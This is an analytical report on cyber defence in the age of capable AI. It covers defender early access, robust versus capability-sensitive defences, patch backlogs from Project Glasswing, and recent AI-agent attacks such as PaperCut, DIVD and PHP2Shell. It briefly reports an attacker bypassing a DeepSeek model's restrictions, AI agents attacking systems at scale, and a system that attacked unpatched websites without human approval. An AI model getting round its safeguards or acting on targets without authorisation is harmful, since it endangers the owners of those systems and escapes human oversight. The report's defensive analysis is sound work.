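For hospitals and utilities, the sequence of release matters more than the number of days. The government can have a model for up to a month before they do, and the order sets no minimum time between release to trusted partners and release to the public. A developer could follow the framework and still give trusted partners only a few days' head start over the public.

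### Turning access into repairs

In the zero-day model, a flaw also becomes harmless as soon as the defender finds it. In practice, it stays usable until someone writes, tests and installs a repair. If defenders in the ten-flaw example find eight flaws but repair only four, an attacker who also puts in eight units of effort has 4.8 usable flaws instead of 1.6.

Ee and Kraprayoon argue that early access is wasted without work on this later stage. They compare restricted access to a Covid-19 lockdown, which gains time but does not produce a vaccine. China kept the virus out for about two years, but its vaccines were weaker than the Western mRNA ones and many elderly people had not taken them, so many people died when the restrictions ended. A delay in AI development could likewise leave defenders unprepared when it ends.

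They want a government-backed programme modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the US effort to develop and distribute Covid-19 vaccines quickly. It would have three parts:

- **Triage** means deciding whom to help first. One approach is to start with cloud and security companies, because an improvement to their products reaches many customers. Another is to start with services such as water and electricity, taking into account how long each would need to recover. Software that many sectors share also deserves early attention.
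- **Translation** means turning a model into a tool that fits the work of a particular hospital or water company. National laboratories could supply digital twins, which are simulated copies of control systems, so that a faulty tool does not shut down real equipment. ARPA-H is already spending more than $40 million on finding and repairing flaws in hospital systems.
- **Distribution** means getting the tools into use. Governments could pay for engineers to work inside organisations that cannot hire their own.

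The vaccine comparison makes the job look easier than it is, because a factory can make millions of doses of one vaccine, while a security tool may need changes for every plant that uses it. Ee and Kraprayoon also don't measure how much early access is wasted. But OpenAI similarly acknowledges that access helps only when defenders have training and technical support, even though it has a commercial reason to present access as the solution. It has committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support, which it wants defenders to use within six months.

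Executive Order 14409 covers some of this work. It directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws, check the results, and help prioritise and distribute patches. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency must help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including frontier models where appropriate. The order provides no new money, and the grant review it requires concerns tools for detecting flaws, although repairing flaws often takes longer than finding them.

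A cap on AI training would set defenders back most if better models could speed up repairs. Ee and Kraprayoon think current AI helps much more with finding flaws than with developing patches, so a delay could postpone tools that would clear the backlog of unpatched flaws. The delay would not hold up the training of security staff, which Ee and Kraprayoon say could take years. A six-month adaptation buffer is too short to train them, but a freeze of several years could be long enough.

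## Which defences still work against a more capable attacker

Defences built during a delay have to keep working after AI development resumes, when attackers will have better models. A water company that learns to run its pumps by hand will still be able to do so in ten years if it keeps training its staff, but a program that recognises today's malicious software may need replacing within months.

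### Testing a defence

A defence is capability-robust if, without any change to it, the chance of a successful attack rises little when the attacker becomes more skilled, faster and able to try more often. It is capability-sensitive if it works only while the attacker stays below some level of skill or speed. A successful attack here means one that does lasting harm, so fast recovery also counts as a defence.

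Suppose one company relies on staff who respond to alarms and take ten hours on average to remove an intruder. If their response times follow an exponential distribution, an intruder who needs t hours to do lasting harm succeeds with probability exp(−t/10). A second company relies on offline backups, which are unusable 5 percent of the time no matter who attacks.

| Hours the intruder needs | Chance of finishing before the staff respond | Chance that the backups fail |
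|---|---|---|
| 100 | under 0.01% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 37% | 5% |
| 3 | 74% | 5% |
| 1 | 90% | 5% |

The staff's curve starts near zero, climbs steeply once the intruder is about as fast as they are, and levels off towards 100 percent. The backups' curve is flat. A defence is robust if its protection changes little as intruders get faster, but a robust defence is not necessarily a strong one. Against slow intruders, the staff do better than the backups.

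Repeated attempts also raise the risk for the company that relies on its staff, but not for the one that relies on backup copies. Each break-in is a new chance to finish before the staff stop it, so an intruder who needs 30 hours and tries ten times has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40 percent, chance of succeeding at least once. Repeating the attack on the same backup copies leaves the chance at 5 percent, because those copies either work or they don't.

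AI has already made attempted cyberattacks very cheap. Lahousse (2026), in *AI agenten bij Vlaamse gemeenten en het DIVD*, describes a criminal whose AI agent attacked 19,979 installations of Metabase, a data analysis program, and took full control of 1,093. The agent used no zero-days and succeeded against only 5.5 percent of its targets, but the AI model cost about $27 in total, or 2.5 cents per takeover, according to the criminal's own records.

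An attacker's skill, speed and number of attempts do not have to rise together. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a clear increase in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to Lahousse, the centre believes these attacks show no new abilities and exploit old weaknesses faster, more persistently and at lower cost. They are therefore good evidence of how defences cope with speed and repetition, but weaker evidence of how defences would cope with greater skill.

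### Earlier versions of the distinction

In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures the equipment and learns how it works, so that only the key has to be secret. Cryptographers have worked with this principle since. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. An attacker who tries a trillion of them every second for a year has about a 1 in 10¹⁹ chance of finding the right one, and a machine a million times faster raises that only to about 1 in 10¹³. Keeping a system's design secret offers no such margin, especially against AI models that can read and analyse code quickly.

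Provable security shows mathematically what an attacker cannot do. In 1949, Claude Shannon proved that a random key as long as the message, used only once, gives perfect secrecy. If M is the message and C is its encrypted form, then P(M | C) = P(M), so an attacker who sees C learns nothing about M, however much computing power they have. Keys that long are impractical for most purposes. Many modern systems instead have a conditional proof that anyone who could break them could also solve a mathematical problem believed to be very hard.

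The counterpart in biology is pathogen-agnostic defence, which works the same way whatever the pathogen, so nobody has to identify it first. Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, lists air filtering, ventilation and germicidal ultraviolet light as examples that reduce the spread of airborne disease. *Perspective: Lessons from Cybersecurity for Biological AI Safety and Regulation* argues that fixed lists of known threats are poorly suited to the new pathogens that AI tools could help people design. It recommends that biosecurity copy a change in cybersecurity, where many designers stopped relying on a guarded perimeter and now assume that an attacker will get inside.

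Buterin also wants more defences that protect targets ("armor the sheep") and fewer that go after attackers ("hunt down all the wolves"). Finding every possible attacker would take a dominant power with universal surveillance, and he warns that a powerful AI system could take over such top-down defences and use them to attack. Protecting targets avoids this problem but does not guarantee a robust defence. For example, an antivirus program protects a single computer but may recognise only known malware.

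### What makes a defence robust

Some defences rely on a physical limit. A mechanical relief valve opens when the pressure gets too high, whatever commands the control computer sends. To stop it from opening, an intruder would have to go to the valve and jam it, so better hacking does not help.

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification. The proof can cover every possible input, including those that no tester thought of. If the proof holds and the specification is right, even a more capable attacker can't find a flaw of the kind the proof rules out.

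Defenders can also delete data so that there is less to steal. In November, a hacker with little technical skill used an AI agent to steal data from a supplier to 82 municipalities in Flanders, which have about 1.2 million residents in total. 444's *Egy amatőr hacker 1,2 millió belga lakos adatait lopta el AI segítségével* (2026) reports that the files were unencrypted, that the supplier had not separated its customers' data, and that the stolen records included identity and bank account numbers. Even a more capable attacker could not have stolen records that the supplier had already deleted.

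Recovery still works against a more capable attacker if it does not depend on how the attack was made. A hospital can restore its files from a clean offline copy whether it lost them to a criminal, an AI system or a fire. The copy does not prevent theft, so an attacker could still harm patients by publishing their records.

Rules that refuse everything by default mostly still work against a more capable attacker. Eurasia Review's *When Five Minutes Is Too Late* argues that systems should refuse unauthorised requests where the data is stored, before investigators have recognised a threat. A computer can also be set to run only programs on an approved list. This blocks new malware, however original, because it isn't on the list, but an attacker may still find a flaw in an approved program.

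### What makes a defence sensitive

Screening against a list of known threats misses new ones. A DNA supplier that compares orders with the sequences of known pathogens may stop someone who copies one of them, but a more skilled attacker could design a sequence that matches none of them.

Defences that look for suspicious behaviour work only if the attacker does something recognisable. The safeguards on AI models partly work this way. The Flemish attacker bypassed the restrictions on a DeepSeek model, and 444 reports that the AI assistant then blocked only 41 of 5,800 commands.

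Human reaction time sets another limit, as an intrusion at the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD) showed. DIVD's researchers, mostly volunteers, look for software flaws and warn the owners of vulnerable systems. On 21 September 2026, attackers using an AI agent broke into DIVD through two zero-days in its helpdesk software, Zammad. Help Net Security's *AI agent used Zammad zero-days to breach Dutch vulnerability disclosure non-profit* (2026) reports that the flaws together let the attackers hijack sessions, run their own code and gain full control of the machine within seconds. They then reached other services and copied data.

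DIVD detected the attack after 19 minutes, but 19 hours passed before the response began, and containment took another nine hours, according to an analysis of DIVD's own report by the security company Symantec, cited in Infosecurity Magazine. Detection took only about 1 percent of the total time, so an instant alarm would have made little difference unless people had also acted on it sooner.

Lahousse reports that, in a set of other attacks, the security team Unit 42 found that the median time between commands fell from 23.9 seconds with human attackers to 1.4 seconds once an agent took over. At those speeds, a human could issue about 2,900 commands in 19 hours and an agent about 49,000.

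Faster responses by staff would help, but probably not enough. TechTarget's *News brief* reports that intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move beyond the first machine they entered. Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At “Machine Speed”* (2026) reports that attackers using ARTEX, a free AI hacking tool, sometimes gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target. In one incident Microsoft described, an agent went from searching for exposed passwords and keys to extracting secrets from a cloud service in five minutes. Eurasia Review cautions that this is a single case and does not show how long such attacks normally take.

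Even DIVD's 19 minutes may be a poor guide to future detection times. DIVD called the attack "loud and very very messy" and said the agent had tried passwords on many accounts at once, which disrupted its own attempt to intercept traffic. A more capable agent might make fewer such mistakes and stay hidden for longer.

DIVD had also segmented its network, dividing it into sections with restricted connections between them. The segmentation was in place during the hours when nobody was responding. DIVD credits both segmentation and its response team with keeping the attackers from getting further in, so the incident does not show how well segmentation would have worked alone.

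### Twelve defences compared

The table ranks twelve defences from most robust to most sensitive. The placings are judgements and assume that each defence is in place and used properly.

| Defence | Place on the spectrum | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical relief valve | Robust | It opens at a set pressure, whatever the control software does |
| Deleting data that nobody needs | Robust | An attacker cannot steal what no longer exists |
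| Air filtration | Robust | It removes airborne particles without identifying the pathogen |
| Tested offline backups | Robust | Restoring the data does not depend on how the attacker destroyed it |
| Encryption with a long random key | Mostly robust | Guessing the key is hopeless, but the mathematics or the key storage may fail |
| Formally verified software | Mostly robust | The proof covers every input but only the properties in the specification |
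| Physical security keys for logging in | Mostly robust | A stolen password is not enough, but some accounts may have a weaker way in |
| Isolated networks | Intermediate | They block remote access, but people still carry files and devices in |
| Installing security updates | Intermediate | An update removes a flaw, but the attacker may get there first |
| Vaccine against one pathogen | Fairly sensitive | A skilled attacker could alter the pathogen or choose another |
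| Checking DNA orders against a list | Sensitive | New or disguised sequences may match nothing on the list |
| Alarms that staff must act on | Sensitive | The attacker can avoid detection or finish before anyone responds |

Security updates are in the middle because an update protects well once installed, but its release also helps attackers. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* describes a system Google found that compared software before and after a security fix, worked out what the fix had repaired, and, without human approval, attacked websites that had not installed it. As such systems get faster, organisations will have less time to install each update.

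The recent attacks partly support this ranking. The Flemish hacker also targeted more than fifty organisations in Belgium, France and Switzerland, and 444 reports that he failed against those that used multi-factor login (a second proof of identity besides a password), limited which internet addresses could connect, and checked their servers. The security company Eye Security says that AI agents work around missing or weak protections but do not break the ones that are in place. This is not always true, since the attackers at DIVD used flaws that nobody had a fix for. The Flemish attacker relied on known weaknesses, so his failures are weak evidence of how well the same protections would work against someone much more skilled.

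### Where the distinction breaks down

Much of today's encryption relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a useful time but that a large enough quantum computer could. Security proofs for this encryption assume that those problems are hard, so they would no longer guarantee security against an attacker with such a computer. The Dutch National Cyber Security Centre is urging organisations to switch to encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Metronieuws' *NCSC* (2026) reports the centre's warning that attackers can store encrypted data now and decrypt it later, which means that switching in five years would not protect anything copied before then.

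A correct proof about software can also miss a danger that the specification left out. Buterin thinks cybersecurity will eventually favour defenders strongly, because developers with good AI tools could find or rule out flaws before releasing their code, though he acknowledges that he is more optimistic than most experts. He expects some flaws to remain because human intentions are hard to specify, but argues that this difficulty should matter less for narrow questions, such as whether an intruder can gain full control of a critical machine. That seems reasonable for the software, although the proof would not cover faulty hardware or a bribed administrator.

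Isolating a network from the internet has failed to stop a determined attacker. In 2010, security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a worm aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant's control network had no direct connection to the internet, but the worm could spread on USB sticks, and contractors probably carried it in without knowing. It used four zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the vendor, and looked for the Siemens software that engineers used to program the plant's controllers. It then changed the speed of the centrifuges that enriched the uranium, and showed operators recordings of normal readings while the machines failed. Outside analysts estimated that Iran lost about 1,000 centrifuges. Press investigations attributed the worm to the United States and Israel, neither of which has officially acknowledged it.

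Isolation still made the attack much harder, since few groups in 2010 could have combined that many zero-days with detailed knowledge of an enrichment plant. More capable AI could give more people these skills. An isolated network therefore protects well until attackers reach a high level of skill and then fails, so it belongs in the middle of the table.

People also undo protections that get in their way. An engineer may connect an isolated machine to the internet to avoid driving to the site, or a manager may exempt a few accounts from using security keys. Suppose 99 percent of the accounts at a large company have a key. An attacker who picks ten accounts at random has about a 10 percent chance of reaching at least one without a key, and with a hundred accounts the chance is about 63 percent. The keys are as robust as before, but the company's protection now depends on how many accounts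 an attacker tries.

Many organisations never install the robust defence. In the Flemish case, the supplier had protected its administration system with a weak password. The Brussels Times' *Biggest cyberattack in Flanders yet* quotes the security expert Eddy Willems, who called the lack of multi-factor login the biggest mistake. Old software is a similar problem. YAC News' *AI tool ARTEX hacked GitLab in 35 minutes, Dutch NCSC says* (2026) reports a laboratory test in which it cost €2 for ARTEX to take over an outdated server running GitLab, a platform for storing code.

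A sensitive defence can then do more good if it is easy to install and someone keeps updating it. During an attack lasting several days, a researcher at Eye Security found Chinese text in ARTEX's program that made the agent abandon a target. Eye Security set a customer's firewall to answer the agent's requests with that text, and the attack traffic fell. An ordinary refusal had led the agent to keep trying. This defence is about as sensitive as a defence can be, because ARTEX's users could defeat it by editing the program, but it could be used while the attack was still under way.

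How long such a defence stays useful depends on how often defenders update it. Suppose a filter stops 90 percent of attacks on the day of an update, and this share halves every month as attackers learn to evade it. With monthly updates it stops about 65 percent on average, and with yearly updates about 11 percent. Now suppose a robust defence stops every attack, but only a fifth of organisations have installed it. If attackers choose targets at random, it stops 20 percent of attacks, which is less than the filter stops with monthly updates but more than it stops with yearly ones. If attackers adapted twice as fast after AI development resumed, the filter would stop only 49 percent with monthly updates, and defenders would have to update it every two weeks to get back to 65 percent.

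## Finding and repairing flaws in existing software

A security update protects a computer only after somebody finds a flaw and confirms that it is real, a programmer writes a repair, the software's maker releases it, and the people who run the software install it. AI has sped up finding flaws far more than the other steps. A delay would give people time to catch up on repairs, but the benefit depends on how fast they work and whether flaws ever become scarce.

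Finding a serious flaw can now be very cheap. Searchlight Cyber (2026) describes how its researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra in July to find a flaw in the core of WordPress, which runs hundreds of millions of websites. The flaw let an attacker run code on a site without logging in, and nobody had found one of that kind in the WordPress core for almost a decade. The search took about ten hours and cost about $25 in computing.

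### Project Glasswing

The largest public test of the later steps is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April to give defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview. It had eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 flaws of all kinds, 400 of them serious.

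Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that firms such as Microsoft and Cisco patch their own products quietly, so outsiders can't tell how many of those flaws the firms have repaired and can measure only the open-source part of the project. In that part, Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 programs, many of them maintained by volunteers.

By May, Mythos had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in this code and rated 6,202 of them serious. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of those rated serious. They judged 1,587 to be real and 1,094 to be as serious as the model had estimated. Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, including some that nobody had checked first, and the maintainers had repaired 75 of them.

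The table covers flaws of every severity. The May figures come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the later ones come from Anthropic (2026). The last two rows are calculated from these figures.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to be repaired | 97 | 629 |
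| Share repaired | 6% | 12% |
| Flaws outstanding | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that had been repaired doubled between the two dates, but the backlog tripled. Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day over that period, and maintainers repaired about three. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic reported nothing more. The real backlog is probably smaller, because Anthropic misses some unannounced repairs and some of the reports will turn out to be wrong.

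Twelve percent of reported flaws is a better estimate of the repair rate than VulnCheck's figure of less than 1 percent, although the 12 percent rests on Anthropic's own records. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 repairs out of 37,966 findings. The larger number appears to be Anthropic's total of candidates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as distinct crashes or suspected flaws that nobody has checked yet. The 217 comes from a public ledger that Anthropic updates infrequently, and VulnCheck itself has traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found the May data "fishy" and objected that Anthropic would not release the details.

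VulnCheck has a stronger point about false alarms. Anthropic now runs a service, OSS Scanner, that leaves maintainers to check the findings themselves. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports, accepted six as low-severity flaws and not yet assessed the other nine. Anthropic claims that 94.2 percent of findings are real, but that rate is for findings that security firms have reviewed. Thirty-four reports to one project are a small sample, but each false report takes time from people who could be writing repairs. CIS's *Security Stagflation* attributes the closure of bug-report programmes at curl and HackerOne to the backlog.

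Better reports help maintainers deal with flaws. A security engineer at the PHP Foundation, which supports the PHP programming language, sent maintainers a test that reproduced each suspected flaw and let them decide whether it was a security problem. The foundation's *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* (2026) reports only one negative response from a maintainer. Repairs also go faster when the finder owns the code. Anthropic says its business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and attributes the speed to the customers fixing their own programs. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* said the company would shift its support from finding flaws towards repairing them and getting the repairs installed.

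### How long installation takes

The median time to fully patch flaws on a list kept by the US cybersecurity agency CISA rose from 32 days to 43, according to Verizon's 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report (cited in SecurityWeek, 2026). The list covers flaws that attackers are known to have used, so these patches are among the most urgent updates an organisation has to install.

Organisations fully patched only 26 percent of the flaws on that list, down from 38 percent a year earlier. Since most repairs were unfinished, the 43-day median presumably covers only completed ones, so the typical wait is longer. Anthropic's figure of two weeks for the average repair of a serious Mythos finding probably also leaves out unfinished repairs, since maintainers had repaired only 75 of 530 when it was published.

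Part of the slowdown came from a heavier workload. IT Brew's *By the numbers* reports that the median organisation had 16 flaws from CISA's list to patch in 2025, up from 11 in 2024. Abbasi (2026), whose company Qualys supplied more than a billion repair records for the study, says in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* that defenders are working harder than ever and still falling behind.

Attackers have meanwhile become faster. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) estimates that the mean time to exploit a flaw has fallen to −7 days, meaning that attackers first use a flaw an average of seven days before its patch is released. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports a mean of 63 days in 2018 and −1 day in 2024.

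A few flaws that attackers used in secret for months can pull this average below zero. If attackers first used nine flaws three days after the patch and a tenth 97 days before it, the mean would be −7 days, even though the patch came first in nine of the ten cases. The average also leaves out flaws that nobody exploited. Adding the 7 days to Verizon's 43 would not give the typical period of exposure, because the 7 is a mean for the earliest attack on anyone and the 43 is a median for finishing repairs inside an organisation.

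Both reports also cover the period before Mythos. Verizon's data end in October 2025, according to Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), and the main figures in M-Trends, by Google's security company Mandiant (2026), come from investigations in 2025. Two episodes from the second half of 2026 provide more recent evidence.

### PaperCut

In late August, the maker of PaperCut, a program for managing office printers, confirmed that attackers were exploiting two flaws in it and released emergency patches. The flaws then became n-days, which are flaws that the maker has disclosed but some users have not yet patched. According to GreyNoise's *Agents Gone Wild*, on 31 August an attacker who was probably a Russian speaker built a private copy of a PaperCut network and used AI to develop an attack on it.

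Help Net Security's *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations* (2026) reports that the attacker went from an empty workspace to the first real victim in under four hours. AI agents then broke into at least 440 PaperCut installations at 395 organisations in 48 countries, including 11 organisations within 26 seconds. The agents ran on an existing DeepSeek model, so a cap on new training runs would not have prevented the campaign. An organisation that took 43 days to install the patch would have been exposed throughout that time.

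The agents collected login details from 280 victims but gained full administrator rights over the network at only 12. Clubic's *Assisté par des centaines d'agents IA* reports that the attacker still set the aims and decided what to do with each break-in, and that some victims saw no further activity for days because he had not given new instructions. A more autonomous system might not have waited for them. PaperCut also advised customers to block access to the server from the public internet, which is often quicker than testing and installing a patch.

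### PHP2Shell

PHP runs about 70 percent of websites. In October, two critical flaws in PHP, together called PHP2Shell, caused problems at almost every step, from repairing the code to installing the fix. When PHP ran out of memory, it went straight to its clean-up routine and could leave half-built data behind. An attacker could shape that data so that the clean-up routine ran the attacker's code.

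Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) reports that PHP's maintainers had known about the underlying problem for two years. They did not consider it urgent at first and kept changing their minds about how to repair it without breaking other people's extensions. Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* (2026) adds that the PHP Foundation has one full-time employee (its executive director) and 14 contractors, most of them part-time. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* (2026) says that researchers at the security company Calif found the two flaws in August with help from an AI model, though a person chose where to look.

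The foundation planned to release the repair on 22 October, after giving the companies that package PHP time to prepare. The secret did not last that long. TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempted attack on one of its decoy servers on 17 October, and does not know how the attacker had learned of the flaws. Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) gives the later sequence:

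- **20 October, about 15:00 UTC.** The flaws' catalogue numbers began to spread online, and the foundation later moved the release forward by a day.
- **20 October, about 20:00.** Calif accidentally published a video of a working attack. It deleted the video, but copies circulated.
- **21 October, 07:41.** Chainguard, a security company that had received the repair in advance, published repaired packages more than six hours early. Attackers could compare them with the old version to work out what had changed.
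- **21 October, 14:00.** The foundation released the repair to everyone.

Organisations including London's Metropolitan Police took websites offline as a precaution. Three weeks later, according to ITPro, attackers had made millions of attempts, but investigators had confirmed only a handful of break-ins. TechRadar quotes a researcher who partly credits address space layout randomisation, a feature that moves a program's code and data around in memory so that attackers cannot predict their location. The feature was already running before anyone knew about these flaws. The researcher expects attackers to get better at evading it, so the low number of break-ins is not a reason to postpone the update.

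The table brings the measurements together.

| Step | Evidence of speed |
|---|---|
| Discovery | About ten hours for the WordPress flaw |
| Confirmation | Reviewers had checked 28% of Mythos's serious open-source candidates by May |
| Repair | Maintainers had repaired 12% of reported open-source flaws by November |
| Release | PHP allowed weeks for coordination, and the secret leaked |
| Installation | Median of 43 days, with only 26% of known-exploited flaws fully patched |

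Installing patches is usually the slowest step for software with a well-staffed maker, but much open-source software now takes even longer to repair. The usual timetable for disclosure is also suited to slower attackers. People who find a flaw normally publish its details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch appears, so that users have time to update. But attackers were using the WordPress flaw less than two days after its patch came out.

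### Whether flaws run out

In a 2014 talk, the security analyst Dan Geer asked whether software flaws are sparse or dense. Each repair makes a program noticeably safer if it has few flaws, but if it has a great many, an attacker who loses one can soon find another, and defenders could spend an entire delay on repairs with little effect.

Eric Rescorla leaned towards the second view in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005). He studied a public database of flaws and found at most weak evidence that people discovered fewer as a program aged. He also argued that attackers would rarely have found the same flaw by themselves, and that publishing it exposes everyone who does not install the patch. The PaperCut campaign fits his point about unpatched users, although attackers were already using those flaws before the maker disclosed them.

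*Milk or Wine* (2006), by Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter, offers more encouraging evidence. It tracks the flaws reported over seven and a half years in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers pay unusual attention to security. Of those flaws, 62 percent had been in the code since before the study period began. Researchers reported these old flaws less and less often, which suggests that fewer remained, but half of them took at least 2.6 years to find.

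In the RAND report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart examined about 200 secret exploits and found that they lasted 6.9 years on average before someone else exposed them. In a typical year, outsiders discovered only about 5.7 percent of the flaws in a stockpile. If defenders rarely find the flaws that attackers hold, repairing the flaws they do find removes few of the attackers' options.

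AI may be making it more common for different searchers to find the same flaws. VulnCheck reports that the number of Glasswing findings marked as duplicates rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November. It had predicted that other people would find flaws that were left unrepaired for too long. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that more overlap favours the defender. But such a sudden jump probably also partly reflects a change in record-keeping, so it is only weak evidence that searchers are starting to run out of flaws to find.

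A simple calculation connects these findings to the length of a delay. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws that existing models can find, that defenders remove them at a steady rate that would halve the number each year, and that programmers add 50 new ones a year. The number left after t years is:

N(t) = 50/ln 2 + (1,000 − 50/ln 2) × 2^(−t)

The fixed part of the formula, 50/ln 2, is about 72. At that level, defenders remove flaws only as fast as programmers add them.

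| Years of repair | Flaws left |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 536 |
| 2 | 304 |
| 3 | 188 |
| 5 | 101 |
| 10 | 73 |

Most of the benefit of searching for flaws comes in the first three years. After that, introducing fewer new flaws helps more than further searching. If programmers introduced 25 new flaws a year instead of 50, the number remaining in the long run would also halve, to 36.

Removing half the flaws each year is optimistic by past standards. At the pace Ozment and Schechter observed in OpenBSD, where half the old flaws surfaced within 2.6 years, about 550 would remain after three years. If flaws lasted as long on average as the exploits in RAND's study, about 770 would remain. AI has made faster discovery realistic, but the Glasswing backlog suggests that repairs have not kept up.

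### What a stronger model would still find

The calculation so far counts only flaws that existing models can find. As in the ten-flaw example, stronger models may find others when AI development resumes, and programmers keep introducing more of these hidden flaws during the delay.

The next table shows a program after three years. It assumes that new code contains hidden flaws in the same proportion as old code.

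| Hidden flaws at the start | Total after three years of repair | Total with no repair | Reduction due to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 188 | 1,150 | 84% |
| 1,000 | 1,338 | 2,300 | 42% |
| 10,000 | 11,688 | 12,650 | 8% |

The same three years of work therefore remove most of the flaws or hardly any, depending on how many more flaws the next model can find.

Firefox offers a rough test. Anthropic reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. The bottom row of the table would be the closest match if Opus had already found everything it could. But Mozilla might have found many more flaws by running Opus for longer, and the counts alone don't show how much searching went into each. The tenfold difference therefore probably overstates how many flaws Opus was unable to find.

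Mozilla's later experience is still a reason not to rely on the top row. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 high-severity flaws months after Mozilla had fixed the earlier 271. The 81 include only serious flaws, so comparing the two counts doesn't show a trend. A fair test would be to run an older model until it stopped finding new flaws, repair the ones it found, and then run its successor on the same code. Governments would learn far more about the value of a delay from such a test than from another large count of findings.

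PHP's history is a similar reason for caution. heise online's *PHP security check uncovers critical vulnerabilities* (2025) describes a 2024 expert audit that took almost two months, found 27 flaws and judged the code favourably overall. The PHP2Shell flaw emerged two years after the audit. Soon after it was fixed, TechRadar's *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* (2026) reported that PHP had disclosed another flaw that could let an attacker run code, though only on websites with an unusual configuration.

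Repairing most of a program's flaws reduces the risk by less if attackers are good at finding the rest. Suppose an attacker has a 0.1 percent chance of finding and using any particular flaw within a week. The chance of at least one success is 68 percent if the program has 1,150 flaws, and 17 percent if repairs reduce that number to 188. If a better AI model raises the chance for each flaw to 1 percent, the attacker is almost certain to succeed against the unrepaired program and has an 85 percent chance against the repaired one.

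Repairing flaws during the delay therefore helps most against criminals who still use older or downloadable models when development resumes. Against the newest models, the main benefit may be that maintainers start without a backlog. They could begin repairing newly found flaws at once and waste less of any early access they get to those models.

### Software that nobody maintains

None of this helps a program or device whose maker has stopped repairing it. Its removal rate in the calculation is zero, so a router with 1,000 flaws still has 1,000 after three or ten years of delay.

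Tom's Hardware reports that nearly 73 percent of PHP installations were running versions the project no longer supported, and that about 7.7 percent of PHP sites were still on version 5, which lost support in 2018. The 73 percent figure overstates how many were unprotected, because some Linux distributions write their own fixes for old versions. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that PHP published source code fixes for versions 7.4 to 8.1 that people could build themselves, but nothing for versions 5.4 to 7.3, although the affected code goes back to 5.4.

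Owners of unsupported software may become less safe during a delay, because each repair to a supported version also helps attackers find the flaw in the old one. The owner can move to a supported version, pay someone else for a repair or take the machine off the internet. Replacement is harder for industrial equipment built to run for decades. The extra years help only if the owner uses them to get rid of the old system.

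## Rebuilding software so that whole classes of flaw disappear

Repairing flaws one at a time leaves those that no current model can find. Developers can remove some of these by changing how they build software. They can use a language that rules out a common kind of mistake, prove that a program does what it should, or divide it into parts so that a flaw in one exposes little of the rest. Rewriting programs and proving them correct used to cost too much for most software, but AI is making both cheaper.

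### Memory-safe languages

Much of the world's most important software is in C or C++, languages that do not check whether a program stays inside the memory set aside for its data. Wallach (2026), in *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all*, gives an example of what can go wrong. A simplified version looks like this:

```c
int allowed = 0;
char typed[8];
strcpy(typed, input);
if (strcmp(typed, "s3cret") == 0) allowed = 1;
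if (allowed) open_door();
```

The program has room for eight characters, but `strcpy` copies everything the user typed, however long. The extra characters spill into neighbouring memory. If `allowed` is stored there, they change it from zero to another number, and the door opens without the right password. This error is called a buffer overflow. In another common error, called use after free, a program keeps using memory it has already given up, which may now hold an attacker's data.

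Rust, a language about as fast as C, prevents most errors of this kind. A Rust program tracks the length of each array and stops before writing past the end. Each piece of data has a single owner, and the program frees the memory once, when the owner is no longer in use. The compiler, which turns source code into a program that can run, rejects code that might use memory after it has been freed. Programmers can bypass some of these protections in blocks of code marked "unsafe", which they need for controlling hardware or calling C libraries. Wallach says roughly 70 percent of reported flaws in critical systems such as Windows and Chrome involve memory errors.

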